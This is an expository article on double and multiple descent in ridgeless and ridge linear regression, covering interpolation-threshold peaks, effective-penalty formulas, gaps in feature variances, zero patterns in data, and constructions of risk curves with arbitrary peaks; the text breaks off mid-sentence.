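# Multiple descent and negative ridge penalties in linear and random-feature regression

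## Why does test error peak when parameters equal samples?

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of features, such as floor area and age. The weights are the model's parameters, and a fitting procedure chooses them so that the predictions match a set of training samples. The test risk is the model's expected squared error on new cases. Textbooks plot test risk against the number of parameters as a U-shaped curve. Models with too few parameters miss real structure, models with too many fit the noise in the training data, and the best model is in between.

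The U-shaped curve is only the left part of the full risk curve. Once a linear model has as many parameters as there are training samples, it can fit those samples exactly. The test risk often peaks sharply at this point, called the interpolation threshold. Past it the risk falls again, although the model still fits every training sample exactly, noise included. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the whole shape "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). In one experiment, they fitted a linear output layer on top of fixed random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and with more features the model eventually outperformed the best of the smaller ones.

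A risk curve can also have several peaks, a pattern called multiple descent. The ridge penalty normally shrinks the coefficients to limit the effect of noise, but test risk is sometimes lowest when the penalty is negative. Both results follow from the same algebra that produces the single peak.

### Small singular values and noise

Take n training samples with p features each. Stack the features into a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and the outcomes into a vector y. The standard model is

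y = Xβ + ε,

where β holds the p true coefficients and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent from sample to sample. Least squares picks the coefficients b that minimise ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression adds a charge for large coefficients and minimises ‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖². Its solution is

β̂ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The number λ is the ridge penalty. In effect it adds λ to every eigenvalue of XᵀX/n before the inversion.

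As λ falls to zero, the ridge solution approaches the ridgeless estimator. With fewer parameters than samples, this is ordinary least squares. With more parameters than samples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the ridgeless estimator is the one with the smallest norm, so it is also called the minimum-norm estimator. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent started from zero reaches the same solution. This is a large part of why the estimator interests people who study neural networks, which are also trained by gradient descent.

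The singular value decomposition shows where the noise goes. It writes X as a sum of terms sⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ, at most min(n, p) of them. Each vⱼ is a direction in feature space, uⱼ is the matching pattern across the samples, and the singular value sⱼ measures how much the training samples vary along vⱼ. In these terms the ridge estimate is

β̂ = Σⱼ [sⱼ/(sⱼ² + nλ)] (uⱼᵀy) vⱼ.

At λ = 0 the bracket is 1/sⱼ. The noise in y has variance σ² along every uⱼ, so the estimated coefficient along vⱼ carries noise of variance σ²/sⱼ². The coefficient is therefore very noisy in directions where the training samples barely vary. A positive λ limits this noise because it keeps the bracket at or below 1/(2√(nλ)).

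Small singular values are likely only when p is close to n. With one sample and one feature, the singular value is |x| and the estimate is y/x = β + ε/x. If x is near zero, the error is very large, and for Gaussian x the expected squared error is infinite. With one sample and a hundred unit-variance features, the only singular value is the length of the feature vector, which is about 10 and almost never small. It is also about 10 with a hundred samples and one feature.

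For independent features of unit variance, random matrix theory puts the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n near (1 − √γ)² when n and p are large, where γ = p/n is the aspect ratio. This value is zero at γ = 1 and positive on both sides.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives a geometric reason. When n is slightly below p, the existing samples span almost all of feature space, so a new sample lies mostly inside that span. Of its squared length, about p, only about p − n comes from the component outside the span. Fitting the new sample's noise exactly requires a large change in the coefficients along that small component. Nakkiran gives the example of p − 1 perfectly conditioned samples whose singular values all equal p. Adding one Gaussian sample is enough to pull the smallest singular value below a constant that does not grow with p.

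### Bias, variance and the single peak

The excess risk is the test risk minus σ², the part that no model can remove. To split it further, hold the training features in place and imagine redrawing the noise many times. The bias is the error of the average estimate, and the variance is the scatter around that average. For the ridgeless estimator Hastie and colleagues write them as

bias = βᵀΠΣΠβ, variance = (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

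Here Σ is the true covariance matrix of the features and Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is its estimate from the sample. Σ̂⁺ inverts the non-zero eigenvalues of Σ̂ and keeps the zero eigenvalues at zero, and Π projects onto the directions the training samples do not cover. So the bias comes from signal in the uncovered directions, and the variance is the sum of the 1/sⱼ² noise terms.

The simplest case has isotropic features, meaning uncorrelated features with unit variance, so that Σ is the identity. Let r² = ‖β‖² be the variance of the signal. As n and p grow with p/n approaching γ, the excess risk tends to

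σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1,

σ²/(γ − 1) + r²(1 − 1/γ) for γ above 1.

The fit has no bias below the threshold, because the samples span all p directions. Above it, the n samples span only n directions. These are random relative to β, so the fit captures a fraction n/p of the signal on average.

For n = 100 and σ² = r² = 1, the table compares these limits with an exact finite-n result for Gaussian features from *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019).

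| p | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n (limit) | Variance (limit) | Bias (limit) | Excess risk (limit) | Excess risk (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.086 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.0026 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 0.0024 | 10.00 | 0.09 | 10.09 | 11.20 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 1000 | 4.7 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

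The limits are about a tenth too low next to the peak and close elsewhere. The exact formula gives an infinite expected risk at p = 99, 100 and 101. Above the threshold, its variance term is σ²n/(p − n − 1), which comes from the mean of an inverse chi-squared variable. That mean is infinite when p and n differ by at most 1.

Hastie and colleagues explain the fall in variance as the model grows through the norm of the estimated coefficients. With more columns in X, the model can fit the same outcomes y using more coefficients, each of them smaller. In the example, the true coefficients have squared norm 1, and the estimate's squared norm is about 10.9 at p = 110, 1.5 at p = 200 and 0.21 at p = 1000. This shrinkage without an explicit penalty is known as implicit regularisation.

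The large model still predicts poorly in this example. Predicting zero has excess risk r² = 1, which the model with p = 50 only matches and the model with p = 1000 slightly exceeds. Past the threshold, the ridgeless estimator can beat the zero prediction only if the signal variance exceeds the noise variance. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, it does so for γ above 1.25. Its lowest risk past the threshold is about 3.5, near γ = 1.8, compared with 5 for predicting zero. The lowest risk overall is still at small γ.

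That last feature depends on what changes along the horizontal axis. In the isotropic formula, each value of p comes with a new β of the same total strength, spread over p features. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, objects that each point on such a curve is a different prediction problem, whereas double descent is supposed to compare small and large models on the same problem.

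Belkin, Hsu and Xu avoid the objection. In their example 100 features carry signal, there are 40 samples, r² = 1 and σ² = 1/25, and the model uses a random subset of p features. The test risk, noise included, is 1.04 with no features, infinite around p = 40, and 0.67 with all 100. Omitted features act as extra noise, so each added feature removes some noise, and the largest model has the lowest risk. If a modeller could add the features in order of true importance, the best model would have no more features than samples. Bach obtains the full curve, including the early dip, by fitting one non-isotropic problem through a growing number of random projections.

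### Adding samples instead of parameters

A parameter-wise curve varies p with n fixed, while a sample-wise curve varies n with p fixed. The peak appears in both because the isotropic risk depends on p and n through their ratio, γ = p/n. When n starts far below p, adding samples lowers γ towards 1, so the sample-wise curve approaches the peak from the overparameterised side.

Nakkiran worked this out for p = 1000, r² = 1 and σ = 0.1. For n below p the excess risk is about

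(1 − n/p) r² + σ²n/(p − n).

At 900 samples this gives 0.19, the lowest value when there are fewer samples than parameters. At 990 samples it gives 1.00, no better than predicting zero. Past the threshold, at 1100 samples, the excess risk falls to 0.10. Simulated averages over 50 trials follow the predicted curve closely. Nakkiran also counts the randomness of X as variance, so the bias there is (1 − n/p)²r². The split between bias and variance therefore differs from that of Hastie and colleagues, but the total is the same. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) adds the finite-sample distribution of the risk, so confidence intervals at two sample sizes can be used to confirm that more data increases the risk.

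The extra samples contain information, yet an analyst with 990 samples could discard 90 and cut the excess risk by a factor of five. The problem is the ridgeless estimator, which has no penalty to adjust as the data change.

The sample-wise peak was also discovered first. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to Vallet and colleagues, who in 1989 saw it in classifiers trained by minimum-norm regression on artificial data. Physicists of that period often plotted the risk against n/p, which combines the sample-wise and parameter-wise curves into one. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings in the limit of large p, that the error falls as soon as n/p moves away from 1. In 2000 Duin published parameter-wise curves on real data that look much like the later double-descent plots. Breiman and Freedman had already derived the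 exact risk for Gaussian data, for p up to n, in 1983.

Loog and colleagues also note that the linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest margin between two classes, showed no peak in Duin's experiments. So the peak depends on the fitting method as well as on the ratio of parameters to samples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses similar linear examples to argue that double descent is not special to neural networks. The linear theory does not settle what happens in networks, though. A 2026 review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, treats the peak as rigorously understood in linear, random-feature and kernel models but describes a complete theory of the broader empirical pattern as still missing.

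### Unequal features and the effective penalty

Real features differ in variance, and the signal is spread unevenly over them. For each of the p principal directions of the feature covariance, the general formula therefore uses the feature variance h and the squared true coefficient g/n along that direction. If E denotes the average over the p directions, the signal variance is r² = γE[gh].

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, derived the limiting test risk in this setting. After a change of variable their result takes three lines:

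κ = λ + γE[hκ/(h + κ)]

A = γE[h²/(h + κ)²]

test risk = (σ² + γκ²E[gh/(h + κ)²])/(1 − A)

The number κ is the effective penalty. Averaged over training sets, ridge regression multiplies the true coefficient along a direction with variance h by h/(h + κ). This leaves the coefficient almost unchanged when h is well above κ and shrinks it nearly to zero when h is well below κ. If the features took the same values at test time as in training, the factor would be h/(h + λ), with h as the sample variance. On new data the larger number κ replaces λ, and Bach calls the difference "self-induced" regularisation.

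The difference comes from the first line, where each direction adds hκ/(h + κ), divided by n, to the penalty. A weak direction, with h far below κ, adds almost exactly h/n, its whole variance divided by n. A strong direction, with h far above κ, adds only about κ/n. The model cannot resolve the weak directions individually, and together they behave like random noise in the features, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty.

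At λ = 0, the equation gives κ = 0 when there are fewer parameters than samples, so there is no shrinkage. When there are more parameters than samples, κ is positive and makes the sum of h/(h + κ) over all directions equal n. That sum is the effective number of parameters, so the ridgeless estimator in a huge model behaves like a shrunken fit with exactly n effective parameters.

In the numerator of the test risk, σ² is the label noise. The other term is the signal that shrinkage misses: a fraction κ/(h + κ) of each coefficient is lost, and its square, weighted by the variance h, counts as error. The division by 1 − A amplifies both. Rearranged, the last line reads

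test risk = σ² + missed signal + A × test risk,

and this form gives some intuition. Whatever the model fails to predict acts as noise on the training outcomes, the fit absorbs part of it into the coefficients, and a share A comes back as error on new cases. As A approaches 1 the feedback runs away, and the risk diverges.

We can check these formulas in the isotropic case, where h = 1 and r² = γg, with λ = 0 and γ above 1. The first line becomes 1 = γ/(1 + κ), so κ = γ − 1. Then A = 1/γ and the missed signal is r²(γ − 1)²/γ². Dividing by 1 − A gives a test risk of σ²γ/(γ − 1) + r²(1 − 1/γ), and subtracting σ² returns the excess risk from before. For γ below 1, κ = 0 and A = γ whatever the variances are, so the test risk is σ²/(1 − γ) and the left side of the ridgeless curve does not depend on the variances.

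The formula also implies that a small penalty greatly reduces the excess risk at the threshold. For isotropic features at γ = 1, κ is about √λ when λ is small, so λ = 0.01 gives κ ≈ 0.105. With σ² = r² = 1, this lowers the excess risk at p = n from infinity to about 4.6. Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty for isotropic features is σ²γ/r². Here it equals 1 and lowers the excess risk to 0.62, below every entry in the table. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports that a small ridge penalty also removed the peak on synthetic and real data.

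Wu and Xu assume that n and p grow in proportion, with p above n. They also require feature variances that stay between two positive constants and features that are linear mixtures of independent variables with bounded twelfth moments. Their formula holds for negative λ down to −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest variance. Bach obtains equivalent expressions on both sides of the threshold. Hastie and colleagues prove a version with explicit error bounds at finite n, but their bounds for the ridgeless estimator exclude a neighbourhood of p = n, where the risk changes too sharply for a uniform guarantee.

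With isotropic features and no penalty, A equals γ below the threshold and 1/γ above it, so A reaches 1 only at the threshold and the risk curve has one peak. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) describes this as a single degeneracy in the spectrum of the data. When the feature variances differ, A can fall after the threshold and then rise towards 1 again at a larger p or a smaller n, and the risk can rise with it.

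## What in the data adds further peaks to linear regression?

Where A rises towards 1 a second time depends on how the feature variances are spread. With more parameters than samples, a ridgeless fit recovers on average a fraction f = h/(h + κ) of each true coefficient, and these fractions add up to n. The formula for A therefore becomes

A = (sum of f²)/(sum of f).

Each f lies between 0 and 1, so A is close to 1 only if almost every f is close to 0 or 1, meaning that the fit recovers n directions almost fully and shrinks the others almost to zero. With equal variances, every f equals n/p, so A is close to 1 only when n is close to p. With unequal variances, A is also close to 1 when the n strongest directions vary far more than the rest. A wide gap in the list of variances therefore produces a peak when the sample size equals the number of directions above the gap.

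### One gap in the variances

Suppose 100 of p = 200 features have variance 1 and the other 100 have a small variance s. The table gives the noise part of the excess risk, σ²A/(1 − A), for σ² = 1. The values come from the formula of Wu and Xu for n below 200 and from σ²p/(n − p) for n above 200.

| n | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.001 | limit as s falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
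| 100 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 15.8 | infinite |
| 133 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 180 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| 200 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

For s = 0.001, the noise part rises to about 15.8 at n = 100, falls to 4.9 at n = 133 and then diverges at n = 200. The peak at n = 100 comes from the strong features, whose columns form a square 100 × 100 matrix at that sample size, just as the full data matrix is square at the isotropic threshold.

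The weak features keep this peak finite. Together the 100 weak directions add 100 × 0.001/100 = 0.001 to the effective penalty. The strong features therefore behave like an isotropic problem at its interpolation threshold with a ridge penalty of 0.001. At n = 100 the equation for κ has the exact solution κ = √s, and the noise part becomes

σ²(1 + s)/(2√s).

This is finite for every positive s. It grows tenfold each time s falls by a factor of 100, from about 5 at s = 0.01 to about 50 at s = 0.0001. At s = 1 it equals 1, which is the isotropic value for 100 samples and 200 features.

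Between the two peaks the fit recovers the strong coefficients almost completely and the weak ones in part. At n = 133 and s = 0.001, the fractions f add up to about 99.8 over the strong directions and 33.2 over the weak ones. In the limit of small s, the noise part between n = 100 and n = 200 simplifies to

σ²[100/(n − 100) + n/(200 − n)].

The term 100/(n − 100), the noise of ordinary least squares on the strong features alone, falls as n grows. The term n/(200 − n), the noise of a ridgeless fit to 200 equal features, rises with n. Their sum is lowest near n = 141, at about 4.8.

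A second peak appears only when the strong variance is much larger than the weak one. With two equal halves and s = 0.1 or 0.02, the noise part rises all the way to n = 200 without a separate peak. At s = 0.01 it has a modest peak of about 5.2 near n = 105, so the threshold in this example is a variance ratio between 50 and 100. Only the ratio of p to n matters here too, so a parameter-wise curve that adds strong and weak features in equal numbers has the same peak at γ = 2.

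Several groups found curves of this kind at about the same time. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) plotted the test error of a regression with 30 features, 15 of which had a much larger variance. The error peaks near n = 15 and again at n = 30, which they called "triple descent". In *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2020) showed that, in a "strong and weak features" model, interpolating the training data can be optimal even when the labels are noisy. Wu and Xu's formula covers any such mixture of positive variances.

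### Many gaps, and peaks during training

With several gaps, the same argument gives several peaks. Bodin and Macris (2022), in *Gradient Flow in the Gaussian Covariate Model*, solved a case with K groups of features of equal size, whose variances are 1, 1/α, 1/α² and so on. Every direction contributes equally to the outcome, and the labels contain no noise. Write u = n/p. As α grows, the test risk for u between k/K and (k + 1)/K approaches

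u(1 − u) / [K(u − k/K)((k + 1)/K − u)] − u,

in units of the signal variance. The denominator vanishes at both ends of each interval, so the risk diverges at u = 1/K, 2/K and so on up to (K − 1)/K. At u = 1 the factor 1 − u cancels the divergence, because at n = p a noiseless linear target can be recovered exactly. K groups thus give K − 1 peaks, and label noise would add one more at n = p.

These peaks can appear without label noise because the signal that the fit misses in the weak groups acts like label noise. The isotropic peak, by contrast, comes entirely from noise.

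For K = 3 the risk diverges at n = p/3 and n = 2p/3. Between these points it never falls below about 2.5, whereas predicting zero gives a risk of 1. The fit beats the zero prediction only once n passes about 0.82p.

Even a tiny penalty can remove the later peaks, because they depend on directions with very small variance. Bodin and Macris plotted three and four groups with α = 10,000, using penalties of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹³ respectively (added to XᵀX rather than XᵀX/n).

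The peaks form at different times during training. After time t, gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, has brought the coefficient along a sample eigenvector with eigenvalue x a fraction 1 − e^(−xt) of the way to its final value, so it fits directions with large eigenvalues first. Well-separated variances produce well-separated clusters of sample eigenvalues, and training fits one cluster after another. With K = 3 and α = 100, a new cluster emerges near n = p/3 and another near n = 2p/3, which is where the peaks are. The first peak forms early in training, and the second develops fully only after t = 10,000. At a fixed n = p, the test risk rises and falls several times as training proceeds, and ripples appear even in the training error.

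The solution assumes that certain averages over large random matrices converge to fixed values, and part of the derivation is not rigorous. Its predictions for the end of training agree with earlier formulas for the same model. The predicted curves also match gradient descent on the real task of classifying handwritten digits as odd or even.

### Samples that vary along different directions

In the examples so far, every training sample comes from the same distribution. Real training sets often pool several sources, and some samples may not vary at all along directions in which others do. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (July 2026) shows that this difference alone can add peaks and gives a rule for where they occur.

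The theory covers Gaussian data in which the samples may have different covariances or depend on one another, if all the covariances share the same principal directions. Rotating the data onto those directions gives a matrix of independent entries with unequal variances. The variance profile is the table of these variances, with one row per sample and one column per direction. A zero in row i and column j means that sample i carries no information about the coefficient along direction j.

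The positions of the peaks depend only on which variances are zero. They can be found from a graph with the samples on one side and the directions on the other, where a line joins a sample to a direction if the variance is not zero. A maximum matching pairs as many samples with directions as possible along these lines, using each sample and direction at most once. Its size equals the rank of the data matrix.

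1. Find every direction that at least one maximum matching leaves unpaired. The ridgeless fit can be biased along these directions and along no others.
2. Delete these directions, together with every sample joined to them. The variance diverges exactly when some set of q remaining directions is joined to only q remaining samples.

Step 2 searches the data for a square block. If only q samples carry information about q directions, the fit along those directions is at its own interpolation threshold. When every entry of the profile is non-zero, the only possible square block is the whole matrix, so the rule gives only the peak at γ = 1.

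An experiment in the paper uses two groups of n/2 samples. Of the p directions, 45% vary only in group 1, 10% vary in both groups, a share ρ varies only in group 2, and the rest vary in neither. For n = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the rule gives divergences at p = 222 and p = 500. At p = 222, about 100 directions vary only in group 1, which has 100 samples. Beyond that point, group 1 has too few samples even for its own directions, so the shared directions depend on group 2. At p = 500, group 2 has 100 samples and 100 directions, 50 of its own and 50 shared.

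As ρ grows, the peak from group 2 moves left until it merges with the peak from group 1 at ρ = 0.35, and the two stay merged for larger ρ. The simulated risk curves follow these predictions. They barely change when Student-t variables with three degrees of freedom replace the Gaussian ones, even though such heavy tails violate the theorem's conditions.

The proof covers a ridge penalty that shrinks to zero as n grows. The same answer is expected, but not proved, for a penalty of exactly zero. The proof establishes the divergence only for data sets that grow by repeating a fixed pattern of zeros, though the divergence is also expected for more general sequences.

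### Augmented and generated data

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with randomly altered copies of each sample, and the copies depend on one another. The paper's experiment starts with 100 base samples with isotropic features and makes five copies of each, randomly shuffling the feature values within consecutive blocks of two or three. All true coefficients are equal, so shuffling does not change the expected outcome. The test error has one peak without augmentation and additional peaks with blocks of either size.

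The matching rule explains these peaks. Shuffling leaves the sum of each block unchanged, so the five copies of a sample have the same block sums, and the 500 rows contain only 100 independent observations of them. The differences between copies account for the other 400 rows and carry information only about how values vary within blocks. For blocks of two, there are p/2 sums and p/2 within-block directions, so the rule gives peaks at p = 200 and p = 800. For blocks of three, it gives peaks at p = 300 and p = 600. Shuffled data are not jointly Gaussian, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the authors conjecture that the result carries over.

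This experiment favours extra peaks because each copy received a fresh label with its own noise, whereas ordinary augmentation reuses the original sample's label. With a reused label, the difference between two copies contains no label noise, so the small singular values linked to the within-block directions have no noise to amplify. The experiment therefore shows that augmentation can add peaks, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

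The test on real features uses gene expression profiles of 9,920 tumour and normal tissue samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas. A generative adversarial network, a model that learns to imitate its training data, was trained on these profiles and generated another 9,920 samples. The network's last hidden layer has 1,024 units and its output layer is linear, so the generated samples vary along at most 1,024 directions. The regression uses 6,144 principal components as features and outcomes simulated from equal coefficients plus noise, with training sets of different sizes drawn from the pooled real and generated samples. The test error, averaged over 60 draws at each size, has two distinct peaks.

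If the real samples varied evenly along all 6,144 directions and the generated ones along 1,024 of them, the rule would give peaks near n = 10,240 and n = 2,048. At n = 10,240, about half the samples (5,120) are real, and only these vary along the remaining 5,120 directions. The real spectrum is far from even, so the rule is only a guide here. Because the outcomes are simulated, the experiment supports a claim about features, not about biological prediction. It suggests that pooling real data with less varied synthetic data can create a peak where comparing the number of samples with the number of parameters would not predict one.

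### Finite peaks and true divergences

Another result in *The Zero Pattern* seems to contradict the two-scale example. If the covariances share their principal directions and are all positive definite (no direction has zero variance), the only peak is at γ = 1, however much the covariances differ. The two-scale covariance is positive definite whenever s > 0, yet its curve peaks at both n = 100 and n = 200.

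The word "peak" means different things in the two results. The theory of the zero pattern locates the points where the variance grows without limit. In the two-scale example that happens only at n = 200, as the theory requires. The peak at n = 100 is finite and stays at 15.8 however large n and p become, as long as their ratio and s stay fixed. In a real data set, the two kinds of peak may look much the same.

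Setting s to exactly zero gives a different curve from letting s approach zero. With s = 0, the weak features vanish from the data, and the noise part diverges at n = 100 and then falls steadily to 100/(200 − 100) = 1 at n = 200. With any positive s, however small, the noise part is infinite at n = 200. As s shrinks, the weak features shrink in proportion to √s, but their coefficients grow in proportion to 1/√s, so the product does not shrink. A ridge penalty far above s but far below 1 removes the divergence at n = 200 and gives nearly the same curve as s = 0. The numerical tolerance of a fitting routine can therefore determine whether the peak at n = p appears.

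Further simulations in the same paper, which replaced the zeros in two-group data with a small variance, support this. The peaks found with exact zeros reappeared as that variance shrank, and were softer when it was moderate. The paper lists a theory for these small variances as an open problem. Wu and Xu's formula already covers them when all samples share a single covariance, but not when groups are pooled.

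The paper also conjectures that positive-definite covariances that do not share principal directions give only the classical peak. Its main test uses three groups of 50 samples, with variances of 1 and 0.1 in directions rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and the only peak is at γ = 1. This fits the conjecture about divergences, but it is weak evidence against finite bumps, because a tenfold difference in variance produces no bump even in the simple two-scale example. A test with variances of 1 and 0.001 would be more informative.

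### Peaks with fewer parameters than samples

For ridgeless regression on a single population of samples, the curve below the interpolation threshold does not depend on the feature variances, so no choice of them can produce a peak there. A peak at smaller γ needs a different kind of data or a different estimator. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (Li and Sonthalia, 2023) gives an example of each.

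Their data example is a mixture. A fraction w of the samples are isotropic Gaussian vectors, and the rest are random multiples of one fixed vector z. With noise variance 1, the excess risk is

wγ/(w − γ) for γ below w,

and the only peak is at γ = w. For n = 1,000 and w = 0.5, the excess risk is 0.5 with 250 parameters, 2 with 400, and infinite with 500. At 500 parameters the model cannot fit the whole training set, because the noisy outcomes of the samples along z all depend on a single coefficient. But the 500 samples along z say nothing about any other direction. The other 500 must determine the remaining coefficients, and there are almost exactly as many of those. This is the square block of the matching rule again. Simulations with 600 parameters agree with the formula.

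The samples along z help estimate only one coefficient, so the total number of samples overstates how much data the model has. By the same reasoning, the predicted peak for the pooled gene data is at 10,240 samples, well above the model's 6,144 parameters.

The other example involves a ridge penalty. The inputs consist of a signal along one direction plus isotropic noise with variance 1/p in each feature, and the outcome depends only on the signal. The penalty, μ², is added to XᵀX. When p is fixed and n varies, Li and Sonthalia prove that the risk has a local maximum at

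p/n = 1/(1 + μ²).

A penalty of μ² = 1 therefore puts the peak at two samples per parameter, and μ² = 4 puts it at five. This was unexpected because in earlier work a penalty lowered the peak or moved it towards more parameters.

This peak has been traced to how the outcomes line up with the singular vectors of the data. Ridge regression gives the same answer as ordinary least squares on a larger data set, with p artificial samples whose outcomes are all zero. These zeros mean that the outcomes are no longer spread evenly over the patterns uⱼ across the samples. Two experiments separate this cause from the change in singular values. Removing the penalty but giving the noise matrix the singular values that the penalty would have produced left the peak at p = n. Replacing the singular vectors with random ones moved the peak to p > n.

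The theorem gives the exact position of this peak, which is small. With μ = 1, the risk formula gives a risk of about 1.09/p at p/n = 0.1, 1.21/p at the peak and 1.17/p as p/n approaches 1, a fall of about 3% after the peak. With μ = 0.1, the peak is much taller, about 5.5/p, but it is at p/n = 0.99, close to the ordinary threshold. A strong penalty therefore moves the peak far from the threshold and nearly flattens it.

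The peaks also depend on which variable is on the horizontal axis. With n fixed at 1,000 and p varied, the risk has a local peak for μ = 0.1 but none for μ = 0.2 or 0.5. For larger μ, the norm of the estimated coefficients still peaks below the threshold, but bias dominates the risk, so the risk has no peak there.

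## Can a risk curve be built with any number of peaks?

The peaks described so far come from a gap in the feature variances or from a pattern of zeros in the data. In *Multiple Descent*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) instead choose the shape of the risk curve first and then construct data that produce it. They fix the number of samples n, add independent features one at a time, and refit the ridgeless estimator after each one. While there are fewer features than samples, a new feature never lowers the excess risk. From n + 8 features onwards, they can choose whether each new feature raises or lowers it.

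At each step the outcome is a linear function of the p revealed features plus noise of variance σ². Hidden features have no effect on the outcome, so revealing a feature adds a coefficient to both the true model and the fitted model.

### Fewer features than samples

A linear fit predicts the outcome of a new case as a weighted sum of the n training outcomes. Let x hold the p features of the new case and let c hold the n weights. With fewer features than samples, the ridgeless estimator uses the shortest vector c that satisfies

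Xᵀc = x.

This is one equation per feature, requiring the sum of the feature's training values, weighted by c, to equal its value in the new case. Any such c predicts correctly when the outcomes contain no noise. With noise, the prediction error has variance σ²‖c‖², so the excess risk is σ²E‖c‖².

This never falls as features are added. Each new feature adds one equation to the list, so every c that satisfies the new list also satisfies the old one. The shortest solution to the new list therefore cannot be shorter than the shortest solution to the old one.

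With two samples, adding one feature can double the noise variance of a prediction. Suppose the first feature equals 1 in both samples and in the new case. The shortest solution is c = (½, ½), and the prediction has noise variance σ²/2. If we add a second feature that equals 1 in the first sample, −1 in the second and 1 in the new case, the only solution is c = (1, 0), and the noise variance rises to σ².

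The argument holds for any feature distribution as long as the training samples span all p directions. The mixture data of Li and Sonthalia break this condition, which is how their risk can peak and then fall in the underparameterized regime. The hidden features must also carry no signal. Otherwise, revealing one can remove more noise than it adds, and the risk curve can be U-shaped again.

The rises in risk below p = n can be as large as desired. To produce a large one, Chen and colleagues draw the new feature from an equal mixture of three normal distributions, centred at −1, 0 and 1, each with a small standard deviation τ. Sometimes all the training values are close to 0 while the new case has a value close to 1. Only very large weights can then satisfy the new equation. Chen and colleagues write in their conclusion that they can also control local maxima in this range, but their theorem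 rules out any fall before p = n, so they control only the size of the rises there.

### One more feature past the threshold

Past the threshold there are more equations (p) than weights (n), so in general no c satisfies them all. The ridgeless estimator uses the c that makes Xᵀc as close as possible to x, which is a least-squares problem. Each new feature adds one more equation for estimating the weights.

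Let t hold the n training values of the new feature, let t₀ be its value in the new case, and write G = (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The rank-one update of the pseudo-inverse gives the new weights:

c_new = c + Gt (t₀ − tᵀc)/(1 + tᵀGt).

The old weights predict the value tᵀc for the new feature, and the update corrects them in proportion to the miss. If t₀ has mean zero and variance m, averaging over it gives

‖c_new‖² = ‖c − Gt(tᵀc)/(1 + tᵀGt)‖² + m‖Gt‖²/(1 + tᵀGt)².

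Suppose the new feature is Gaussian with a small variance τ². On average, the first term is below ‖c‖² by about 2τ²cᵀGc, and the second term is about τ⁴ times the trace of G². For small enough τ, the reduction in the first term exceeds the second term, so the excess risk goes down. Like the weak features in the two-scale example, the new feature acts as a small ridge penalty, and its value in the new case is too small to cancel this benefit.

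Chen and colleagues reuse the three-mode mixture to raise the risk, this time with modes at 0 and ±μ, where μ = 1/τ². If all n training values fall in the middle mode, t has entries of size τ and barely constrains the weights. If the new case falls in an outer mode, t₀ has size about 1/τ². The update then changes the weights by an amount of order 1/τ, so ‖c‖² grows like 1/τ². The probability that both happen does not depend on τ, so a small enough τ makes the average rise as large as desired.

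With one training sample (n = 1), nine standard Gaussian features, σ² = 1 and no signal, the excess risk is the mean of an inverse chi-squared variable with nine degrees of freedom, which is 1/7. The table gives the excess risk after a tenth feature is added.

| Tenth feature | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| none | 0.143 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.125 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | about 1.5 |
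| mixture, τ = 0.1, modes at 0 and ±100 | about 1.1 |
| mixture, τ = 0.01, modes at 0 and ±10,000 | about 64 |

The third row shows why the variance of the Gaussian matters. With a single sample, a wide enough Gaussian could replace the mixture. But with three or more samples, the rise from a Gaussian stays bounded no matter how wide it is, because the training values are too rarely all small at once.

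### The theorem and its conditions

The full construction starts with n + 8 standard Gaussian features, which keep the required averages of G finite. Chen and colleagues then go through the prescribed list of rises and falls, adding a Gaussian feature with a small enough variance for each fall and a mixture feature with a small enough τ for each rise. A later feature does not affect the risk at earlier values of p, so any finite list is possible.

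The first version of the theorem assumes zero signal, so the outcomes are pure noise and the best prediction is always zero. The curve therefore measures only the error that fitting this noise adds to predictions for new cases.

The second version draws each true coefficient independently from a normal distribution with variance ρ². A new feature now brings a new coefficient, which the fit recovers only in part, so the bias rises at every step. For a Gaussian feature with small variance τ², the bias grows by about ρ²τ²(E‖c‖² + 1) and the noise part shrinks by about 2σ²τ²E[cᵀGc]. The falls therefore survive if

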